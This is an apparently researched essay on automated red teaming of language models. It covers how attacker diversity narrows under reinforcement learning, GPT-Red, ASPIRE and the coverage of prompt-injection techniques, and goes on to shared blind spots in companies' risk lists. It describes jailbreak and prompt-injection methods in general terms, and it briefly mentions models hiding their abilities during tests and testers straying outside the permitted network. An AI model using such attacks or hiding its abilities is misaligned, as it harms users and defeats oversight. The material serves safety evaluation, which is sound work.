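*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents the method described earlier for OpenAI's tests of illicit advice, in which one model brainstorms goals and another learns to achieve them. The method generates rewards automatically, partly because no single judge could score every goal. A prompt injection, for example, can aim at anything the user does not want, even a reply in the wrong language.

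Separating goal generation from the attacks keeps an attacker from dropping a goal just because it is hard. The variety of goals then depends on the model that generates them, and models tend to repeat ideas when they brainstorm.

### How much attackers narrow during training

Two papers from November 2026 measured the narrowing directly. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together with GRPO and reportedly saw the attacks become less diverse. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce that result with two openly available models, Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and the smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender.

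In each round, the attacker wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 harmful requests, a classifier judged which ones worked, and the attacker trained on the results. After the attacker had done this twice, the defender trained on some of the successful attacks. The attacker's reward depended only on success. Tava ran the whole process three times, for 12 rounds each, and tested the attacker on 26 other requests.

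Tava measured *attack diversity retention* by calculating the average cosine distance between pairs of the attacker's jailbreaks for each request, adding up these averages, and dividing the total by the same figure for the untrained attacker. A score of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attacker lost nearly 40% of its spread. The share of requests on which its first attempt worked rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

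In two of the runs, diversity rose well above its starting level before it fell, and none of the runs met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity at the checks after four and eight rounds. Tava chose the stopping point after seeing that the scores had fallen, which makes the reported margins of error less reliable. But the three final scores are close together and far below 1.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the process, running each once.

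| Version | Diversity after 12 attacker updates | Diversity after 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trains too | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender never changes | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Defender trains too, attacker learns at half the rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Training the defender seems to delay the narrowing but not prevent it. Even the delay is uncertain, because the first two versions were set up identically for the first two updates, yet had already diverged by the end of them.

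The best evidence on the cause comes from records of individual attacks. Tava matched each attack with the most similar one written for the same request just before the attacker's latest update. In the first half of training, attacks whose match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than attacks whose match had failed, whether or not the defender was changing. Training that rewards success therefore constantly favors attacks similar to those that have already worked.

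By the end of the run in which both models trained, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. In the last six updates, those attacks worked 62% of the time and the others worked 52% of the time. The attacker had mostly stopped using alternatives that still succeeded about half the time, much as the invented attacker stopped using method B. However, every run used the same reward, so the runs do not prove that rewarding only success caused the narrowing.

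The size of the loss also depends on the measure. The attacks grew longer during training, and when Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final score for the same run was 0.68 instead of 0.55. A measure based on shared three-word phrases showed no comparable decline. Both papers also used fairly small, older models, so the percentages may not apply to the attackers that AI companies use.

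Earlier results from training the attacker and defender together were more encouraging. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that this produced attacks 21.8% more diverse, by an embedding measure, than training against a fixed defender. Tava's results after 12 updates also showed a benefit from a changing defender, but after 24 updates the difference had almost vanished. The benefit may therefore depend partly on when researchers stop training.

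### GPT-Red and varied defenders

OpenAI ran into the same problem on a much larger scale while building GPT-Red, an attacker model it announced in July 2026. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training the model used about as much computing power as the later training stages of OpenAI's recent products.

For each attempt, the training software chooses a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal, such as extracting simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, then repeatedly tries it on the defender and revises it based on the response before submitting a final version. Programs and models reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its original task.

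In preliminary experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, though they give no figure for this. Training the attacker against many defenders remedied the problem, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack. In the invented example, method A would stop dominating if some defenders were immune to it, because the attacker would need other methods against them.

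To check, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each defender's weaknesses. This is good evidence that varied defenders make the attacks more varied. But all the defenders named in the paper are OpenAI's own models, so the attacker would earn no reward for an attack that fails against all of them, even if it worked on another company's model.

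GPT-Red's best-known result comes from a copy of a public prompt injection competition, with scenarios it had not trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Part of the difference came from GPT-Red's ability to test drafts on the target. According to Wallace and colleagues, the ordinary model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test drafts.

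The 84% measures success over a list of scenarios that people had written. An attacker could reach it with one very effective method or with fifty. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's attacks as diverse based on reading them, not on a count. They also caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that arrive in the conversation itself. A model trained on one attacker's methods should do well against that attacker, so this figure is weak evidence of how it handles other methods. A better test used attacks that people had written for the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But those attacks dated from 2025, and the people who wrote them had not been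 able to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

### Rewards for new techniques at Google

Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to probe Gemini's defences against prompt injection because searching by hand was slow and inefficient. Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), write that the company's newer system rewards its attacker for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate a model, not new wordings of the same method. This reward should be harder to exploit than one based on distance between texts, as long as the judge can distinguish a new technique from a new wording.

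Damianakis and Psounis also cite a Google result showing how much a general search can miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. When Google restricted the attacker to one family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that family too, but evidently didn't use it enough to find all the attacks that would have worked. A company that had run only the general search would have considerably overestimated its model's safety.

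Google hasn't published its list of techniques or any coverage figure, according to Damianakis and Psounis. So outsiders can't tell how many techniques the reward has produced, or how Google decides whether a technique is new.

### More successes or more vulnerabilities

An automated search for attacks can succeed more often and still find fewer weaknesses. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Google and Michigan State University, presents an attacker that searches for different ways to harm an agent through prompt injection. It first examines the agent's tools and the places where outside content can enter, and maps possible routes from a hidden instruction to a harmful action. Its *explore* expert proposes tests of routes it has little information about, while its *exploit* expert refines and repeats tests that look promising.

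This task is closer to risk identification than GPT-Red's, because the system also proposes what could go wrong. But its scenarios all share one threat model, in which somebody plants instructions for the agent to read.

He and colleagues count each combination of harmful consequence, method and entry point that has worked at least once as a unique vulnerability. They compared the two experts working alone and together.

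| Search | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A company that chose between the first two by success rate would pick the one that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the exploit expert on its own could use only candidates from the initial examination of the agent. Counting combinations can also make a search look broader than it is. For example, three consequences, three methods and three entry points can combine into 27 vulnerabilities, which is more than the exploit expert found but covers only three methods.

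The two measures can also disagree about which defence is best. With no added defence, 52.4% of the attacks worked. The defence PI-Guard reduced this to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. They also note that none of the defences tested by He and colleagues reduced the number of methods that worked.

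A count of vulnerabilities does not show whether most of them are of one kind, so He and colleagues also measured how evenly they were spread over categories:

normalised entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ / ln *K*,

where *p*ₖ is the share of vulnerabilities in category *k*, and *K* is the number of categories. A score of 1 means an even spread, and 0 means that everything falls into one category. If the same formula is applied to the invented attacker's attempts, its score falls from 1 to about 0.16 in ten rounds.

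The score for harmful consequences varied with the language model that ran the attacker. It was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 0.87 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.77 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The score for methods was between 0.76 and 0.80 with all four. So a smaller model may concentrate on fewer kinds of harm even when it uses as wide a mix of methods as a larger one. These scores do not show whether the four models found the same vulnerabilities, since two attackers with equally even spreads could have found entirely different ones.

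### Coverage of a published list of techniques

Coverage figures from different attackers are comparable only if they are measured against the same list. Damianakis and Psounis used PIAtlas, their own previously published taxonomy. It sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, and the version they used has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their attacker, AutoPI, needs no training. It has a language model write an attack for each sub-technique in turn, and can then revise any that fail.

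The researchers compared AutoPI with three recent attackers, PIMiner, CtH and AutoDojo. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model, in up to 949 scenarios from a standard test of AI agents. They counted a technique as covered if it appeared in at least one successful attack.

| Attacker | Techniques covered, out of 34 | Sub-techniques covered, out of 132 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep of the taxonomy | 31 | 78 |
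| PIMiner | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 |

With the same computing budget, CtH broke 84.1% of the scenarios and AutoPI broke 42.9%, although CtH covered ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of CtH's successful attacks included a claim to authority. AutoPI broke more scenarios when it only revised one strong starting attack than when it ran its full sweep with the same number of attempts (67.0% compared with 42.9%), but it covered 20 techniques instead of 31.

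These results give a rough all-miss rate for attackers. PIMiner missed 12 of the 34 techniques, and CtH and AutoDojo missed 13 each. Together the three covered 28, so they all missed the same 6. If their misses had been independent, the average number missed by all three would have been about 1.8 (34 × 12/34 × 13/34 × 13/34).

That is more than three times the number expected by chance, but the comparison assumes that every technique is equally hard to use. Techniques that rarely work against Qwen3.6-35B would be missing from all three lists even if the attackers had nothing in common. All three attackers also ran on Qwen models, and AutoDojo did not attempt the largest and hardest group of scenarios. The numbers are small, so a different target could change them considerably.

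However, the language model was able to use all six of the techniques that the systems had missed. AutoPI made them work with attacks written by Qwen3.6-35B, the same model that wrote the attacks for PIMiner and AutoDojo. Unlike those two systems, AutoPI gave the model a description of each technique and an instruction to use it. Similarly, in LITMUS, a model recognised nearly every risk that someone else had named.

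Each of the 34 techniques succeeded for at least one attacker, including three that AutoPI missed. AutoPI's lead is smaller than it looks in the table, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a rare technique. In samples of 98 successes each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. In a second test with only 41 scenarios, PIMiner and CtH covered more techniques than AutoPI at equal sample sizes, partly because each of their attacks combined several techniques.

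Measuring AutoPI's coverage with the taxonomy it follows also risks circularity. To limit this risk, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label the text of each successful attack without knowing which attacker had written it. They also compared the attacks using embeddings, which do not depend on the taxonomy. By that measure, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied in scenarios where the standard starting attack had failed, but across all scenarios PIMiner's were at least as varied.

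### Why a complete score does not mean a complete list

The same set of AutoPI attacks covers all six classes in the taxonomy, 91% of its techniques and 59% of its sub-techniques. A company could accurately quote any of these figures, so a coverage figure needs to include both the taxonomy and the level of detail used.

Even complete coverage at the finest level would show only that the attacker had used every technique on the list. The list comes from attacks that researchers already know about, so the score leaves out any that are still unknown. Damianakis and Psounis say the list will grow as people catalogue new techniques. If researchers added six techniques that AutoPI had never used, its coverage would fall from 31 of 34 (91%) to 31 of 40 (78%), even though neither the attacker nor the target had changed.

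The labelling can hide such a technique even when an attacker uses it. Claude Opus 5.5 chose labels from the taxonomy, so it could label the familiar parts of an attack but not a part the taxonomy lacked. Normalised entropy has the same limit, because its categories also come from a list. To notice a new technique, someone would have to read the successful attacks that fit the existing labels poorly, or ask why an attack worked when its labelled parts usually fail.

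A low score can also be misleading. Some of the 54 sub-techniques that AutoPI did not cover may not work against the target, and AutoPI may have used others poorly. Still others might have succeeded if AutoPI had not stopped at its first success in each scenario. He et al. likewise do not treat a failed test as proof that a route is safe.

The taxonomy is also limited in scope. It covers how an attacker writes the text, while the test scenarios determine where the text appears and what the attacker wants. The taxonomy has no entry for harms that involve no attacker, such as two agents that each take the other's message as a person's approval. Testing the bill-paying agent with all 132 sub-techniques could therefore still miss that case.

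### Overlap between companies' attackers

Nobody has published a measurement of how much different AI companies' attackers overlap. Damianakis and Psounis explain that the attackers cannot yet be compared, because the companies judge variety by reading the attacks or use unpublished strategy lists. They also knew of no public code for GPT-Red or ASPIRE, so they could not include either in their own comparison.

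There is some evidence that separate searches can find the same class of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found one that was new to OpenAI, and Wallace and colleagues report that Ye and colleagues, working separately, found it at about the same time. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but work on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The overlap could be reassuring, since a company that missed an attack might learn of it from someone else, and it does not show that the two groups also missed the same attacks.

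Companies also share some of their testing materials. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report results on the public competition's scenarios, and Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of its attacks. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google's models are audited with a tool called Gram, which builds on Petri, a framework Anthropic released. Gram's developers changed Petri where they thought it tested poorly for sabotage, so companies that start from the same framework may still run different tests.

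An outside group, such as a government institute, could measure shared blind spots directly without requiring companies to publish their attacks. It could run each company's attacker against the same targets, label the successful attacks with one taxonomy, and publish only how many techniques each attacker missed and how many they all missed. It would also need attacks from people or from a systematic sweep like AutoPI's to distinguish shared blind spots from techniques that do not work on those targets.

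## How one omission can reach several companies

The same omission could reach several companies by different routes. Companies might use the same model, or different models trained on some of the same data. They might give one model several jobs in the same review. They might also start from the same risk lists and benchmarks, or copy one another's published methods. The evidence is most direct for shared lists and methods. The routes involving language models are so far only plausible for risk identification, because the supporting studies are about hiring, forecasting, corporate reports and software.

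### The same model at several companies

When many products depend on one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 contributing experts, calls this a single point of failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, many AI agents will probably run on a few similar models and share their weaknesses.

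Ordinary companies seem to rely on the same few AI suppliers. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. The AI suppliers named in the reports clustered around a small group led by Microsoft. But a company that names a supplier doesn't necessarily use that supplier's products to look for risks.

Sharing a model may be the least likely way for an omission to spread among the largest AI companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI mainly describe testing with their own models. But a small company that builds a bill-paying agent has no model of its own, and may well ask the same chatbot as its competitors to identify risks.

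The closest field evidence comes from the sections of US companies' filings that describe business risks. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, written by one of the study's two researchers, summarises an analysis of more than 5 million sentences from 2019 to 2024. AI-generated sentences increased by 38% after the launch of ChatGPT. Risk sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive over time and less specific to the company. Investors traded less in response to them.

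This is an association, and it concerns how risks are described more than how they are identified. A company with nothing new to report may be more willing to let a model draft the section, and a model can remove detail from the description of a risk that staff found themselves. Still, a reader comparing several such filings could miss a difference between the companies that their staff knew about.

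### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop of a single variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a comparable shock, and even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

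In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, so that its mistakes are independent of the other firm's. Or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Rankings further from the true order are less likely, following a standard formula called the Mallows model. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

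| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it. Both then average 6.18, less than the 6.21 they would have had if both had relied on their staff. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the same list instead of getting a fresh opinion from its own staff.

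Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the staff are, if two conditions hold. The first condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The result applies to some algorithms that are more accurate than the staff, but if the algorithm is accurate enough, both firms gain from sharing it.

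The loss in the example is also only about 0.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

Much of this mechanism doesn't carry over to risk identification. Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but any number of companies can test for the same risk, and each of them needs to. But here too, a tool can be the best choice for each company and still reduce what the companies know collectively. Suppose the staff of three companies each find 70 of 100 risks independently, while a model finds 80, the same 80 for every company. A company that replaces its staff's list with the model's will test for ten more risks. But if all three do so, the number of risks that at least one company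 finds drops from about 97 to 80.

How much that matters depends on whether the companies learn from one another. If they share nothing, each is better off with the model's list, which leaves 20 risks untested instead of 30. If they share everything they find, they would have done better with their staff's lists, which together would have missed only about three risks. Companies lose coverage only if they replace their staff's lists with the model's, not if they use both.

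### Different models with common training

Companies with different suppliers might still receive similar lists. Bengio and colleagues write that apparently independent models may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. One possible cause is *distillation*, in which developers train a model on another model's output. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that distillation speeds up the spread of shared weaknesses, and notes that it can pass on traits that are not visible in the training data. Existing tests of resistance to attack can't show whether models share weaknesses or have different ones.

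Forecasting is a little closer to risk identification than exam questions, because it concerns future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82. Suggested causes include overlapping training data and similar preference training.

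That correlation can't show that the models went wrong for a common reason, although they may well have. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every pair of errors includes the same outcome. If half the events happened and two forecasters picked their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86.

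### One model with several jobs

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that one family of models writes, defends and tests. The same concern applies to a model that lists risks, writes the tests and judges the results. Ghanem uses a formula from older research on software reliability:

chance that a flaw escapes = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

Here *b* is the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given task, *t* is the chance that the tester misses it, and E is the average over all tasks. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the builder and tester tend to do badly on the same tasks.

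Suppose one task in five is hard. The builder introduces a flaw in 30% of the hard tasks and 5% of the easy ones, or 10% overall. The tester misses 60% of flaws in hard tasks and 10% in easy ones, which averages 20% over all tasks. If the builder's and tester's errors were independent, flaws would escape in 2% of tasks. The actual figure is 4%, because most of the flaws are in hard tasks, where the tester misses more. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a *coincident-failure ratio*, which here is 4% divided by 2%, or 2.

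Two people would also tend to struggle with the same tasks, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a shared model is the cause. Ghanem expects a shared model to raise the ratio further, since a model is unlikely to flag a pattern that it tends to write itself. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it across all three roles. The nearest evidence is a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, which Ghanem describes. They collected 48 programs that five coding agents, running 23 models, had written to the same specification. The programs often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

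Ghanem also distinguishes six things two models can share: their training data, their ancestry, their training method and supplier, the tools around them, the way they check work, and the standard they check it against. Switching suppliers removes the overlap in training method and some of the overlap in ancestry. The training data will usually still overlap, and if the new model checks results against the old risk list, the standard is the same.

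This route makes an omission harder to catch within one company, but the omission reaches a second company only if that company has a similar model or list. Anthropic's audit partly fits this pattern because Claude Mythos 5 both ran and judged the investigations, although people wrote most of the scenarios.

### Shared lists and copied methods

Bengio and colleagues name threat modelling and risk taxonomies (organised lists of risk categories) as two prominent ways of identifying risks. Companies that start from the same taxonomy will share its gaps. Their safety frameworks already cover similar risks. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve frameworks monitor only two to four areas of risk, typically chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10% for explaining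 why they left other areas out.

The frameworks have a common history. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic developed the first one with METR and published it in September 2023. METR published a general proposal later that month, and by December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) credits METR with a crucial role in popularising the idea, and describes the contents that METR and the UK government recommend.

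Companies clearly had common templates, but it is harder to say whether they also copied the choice of risks, because separate teams could each have concluded that biological weapons belong on the list. Copying could also affect how strictly companies judge the risks they list. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

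People wrote the frameworks, so an omission can spread between companies without a language model. Models could reinforce the pattern if they are trained on published frameworks and repeat the same categories to the next company that asks. This is a plausible guess, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### Why a better search doesn't fix an incomplete list

In studies that use standard benchmarks, automated red teaming often outperforms human testers. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) disputes the conclusion some people draw from this, that companies need fewer human testers, because a benchmark fixes in advance which harms, attacks and settings count. A better attacker searches that set more thoroughly, but its results contain no information about anything the benchmark omits.

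The argument is sound for a search that stays within a list. It is weaker for language models in general, because people can ask a model to extend the list, and models have sometimes suggested harms that researchers had not considered. Gaikwad replies in effect that noticing a missing category usually requires familiarity with the setting where it matters. Gaikwad says the claim would fail if an automated attacker using an English-centred list found harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings did.

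Gaikwad tested the narrower claim that English benchmarks miss failures in other languages. The test gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The model received each request in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second model labelled its responses as safe or unsafe. Gaikwad excluded the 25 requests about copyright because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so those requests measured ability instead of safety.

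None of the remaining 75 requests produced an unsafe response in English. In each of the other five languages, 5 to 8 of them did, for a total of 35 out of 375, or 9.3%. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance about 0.13% of the time. That calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, though they are five translations of the same 75 requests.

Translation errors could explain some of the unsafe responses, but when Gaikwad kept only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, the rate for each language changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. The labels are a bigger weakness, because they came from a small classifier and no native speakers checked them. The rate for one group of Yoruba requests was 24%, but that was only six responses. Gaikwad presents the test as proof that such failures exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

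The test also did not find a harm that was missing from the list, since all 75 requests came from HarmBench. English-only testing leaves out a setting in which the listed harms occur. Once somebody thinks of adding other languages, a machine can run the tests; Gaikwad's tests took about two hours on a laptop. Thinking of adding them is the difficult step, and Anthropic had already taken it when it listed conversations in other languages among its audit's potential blind spots.

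Gaikwad draws a parallel with cryptography, where academics spent about two decades judging systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, installation mistakes and exploited human procedures rather than from breaking the mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later introduced new classes of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. Gaikwad writes that automated codebreaking improved for decades without producing any of these. The parallel illustrates the danger of a fixed list well, but human experts overlooked those attacks without any influence from language models.

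### Why companies may miss different things

Each AI company has several sources of information that its competitors lack. Their products differ, so a company with a voice assistant may discover that the assistant imitates users' voices, while a company with only a text product has no reason to look for this. Each company sees its own users' complaints, attempted misuse and near misses. Specialists at different companies also have different experience, and Bengio and colleagues report that a red team's members and instructions can significantly change which risks the team covers.

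Outsiders add to this variety. Several AI developers pay them for reporting vulnerabilities, which rewards them for finding what the company missed. Bengio and colleagues note that outside red teams can offer distinct insights, although limited access to the systems makes their work harder.

The safety frameworks also differ, despite their common history. OpenAI divides the risks from autonomous AI into several subcategories, including models hiding their abilities during tests. Google DeepMind covers all four usual areas. Cohere explicitly excludes nuclear risks and self-replication because it considers the research on them immature.

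Common lists can also do more good than harm. Three companies that share a list of 90 out of 100 risks are safer than three with very different lists of 50 each. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18% overall, compared with 54% for a combination of the companies' best commitments. A typical company's immediate problem is therefore that it has adopted too few of the other companies' commitments.

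These are strong reasons to doubt that similar models automatically produce similar companies, but they are weaker for rare risks and new kinds of product, where no company has incidents to learn from. Outside testers may also miss the same risks as a company if its staff choose the areas to test, as OpenAI's staff did in 2024. One company's discovery protects the others only if they hear about it, and Bengio and colleagues describe information sharing in the industry as fragmented.

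### What people miss without models

People with the same training also share blind spots, so companies that use models should be compared with companies that rely on people alone, and neither should be judged against a perfect list. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reviews criticism that expert risk assessments overlook risks outside the experts' experience and concentrate on countries in the Global North. Medicine has some measured miss rates, because hospital teams list possible failures in advance and hospitals record what goes wrong.

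*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports a study of two teams at separate hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team included several professions and listed what could go wrong when staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. The researchers compared the lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The other two involved prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.

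So both teams missed the types of failure behind 41% of the incidents, even though those incidents had already happened in their own hospitals. The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident. But *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a comparable result for lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, where a similar exercise missed 13 of 38 incidents, or 34%.

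Programmers can share mistakes too. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Ghanem still expects a person and a model to share fewer mistakes than two similar models do, because people and models learn differently, but thinks this should be measured for each pair. A reviewer who reads the model's answer first may no longer be independent of it.

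The hospital studies show that groups of people can overlook common failures, so a model that misses many of them could still be an improvement. Nobody yet knows whether models make the omissions of different organisations more alike than professional training already does.

### The missing test

A direct test would recruit several organisations and give them descriptions of the same new AI systems before release. For each system, the researchers would randomly choose which organisations could use language models. Every organisation would use models for some systems and not for others, so that differences in skill would largely cancel out. Some would use the same model and others different ones, to separate those two routes. The organisations would submit dated lists of risks that nobody could change later.

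As incidents occurred, assessors who didn't know which lists came from models would check whether each organisation had anticipated them. The main result would be a comparison between equal-sized groups of organisations, with and without models, of the share of incidents that no organisation in the group had listed. A conventional statistical test would need about 200 incidents in each condition to distinguish a share of 10% from one of 20%, and most new products generate far fewer. To get enough incidents, the researchers could pool many products or also count near misses and faults found in testing.

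Successful prevention would complicate the scoring. If a company listed a risk and fixed it, the incident might never happen and the list would get no credit, while the risks that everyone missed would be most likely to cause incidents. Keeping the experimental lists from the developers would avoid this, but withholding a serious warning would be hard to justify. Counting the faults that developers fix before release would be better.

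Public incident records draw heavily on the news, so they would share its gaps, which vary by country. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that Indian and Israeli outlets gave a substantially smaller share of their coverage to social, economic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four did.

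The closest study so far concerns *penetration testing*, in which people try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours on an identical copy of a network. They chose what to investigate, which makes the task more like identifying risks than a benchmark with a set goal would be.

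People with the model made more valid findings and found weaknesses on more machines, although someone without it had the highest individual score. Those with the model also tested machines outside the permitted area more often. Their attack paths tended to converge, but a person could intervene and send the model in a new direction. The same model failed to break into any internal machine when it worked alone.

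The model therefore helped individuals but made their approaches more alike, and a cross-company test would need to weigh these two effects against each other. Yu and colleagues catalogued 128 distinct findings from all the participants and the model working alone, but their four performance measures apply to one tester at a time. To see whether the group lost coverage, researchers would need to count how many of the 128 findings each set of 20 people made together. That count would still cover only one network, one language model, and a search for security weaknesses that began with a known threat model.

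## Asking one model for varied or opposing views

The easiest way to try to broaden a narrow list of risks is to keep the same model and change the prompt. A team can ask for many answers at once, tell the model to answer as different people, or have several copies of it criticise one another's answers. Earlier results suggest this may work, because models can often describe risks and attack techniques that they don't mention unprompted. But a prompt can only draw out what a model is already able to produce. Most studies tested these methods on stories, product ideas or research proposals, so they provide only indirect evidence about lists of risks.

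### Lists, probabilities and dice

A team that asks for one risk at a time, in separate conversations, will probably get the same few risks repeatedly. If it asks for twenty in one answer, the model can take account of what it has already listed. In *verbalized sampling*, the team also asks for a probability beside each answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, ask the model for five responses with their probabilities or, in a stronger version, only for responses with a probability below 10%.

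They trace much of the repetition to the people whose ratings shape preference training. In their account, a rater's score is roughly

score = true quality + *α* × log(probability of the answer in the base model),

so a positive *α* means that raters favour typical text. Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Among equally good answers, training then turns a probability *p* into one proportional to *p*^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β* and *β* measures how firmly training holds the model to its base version.

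Suppose a base model names three equally important risks 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If *γ* is 3, the trained model names them about 89%, 11% and 0.4% of the time. A request for one risk will almost never produce the third, but a request for several risks with probabilities may produce all three.

Those probabilities reflect how typical an answer is, not how likely the harm is. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states this way, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A team that dropped every risk marked 2% might discard dangers that few people have written about.

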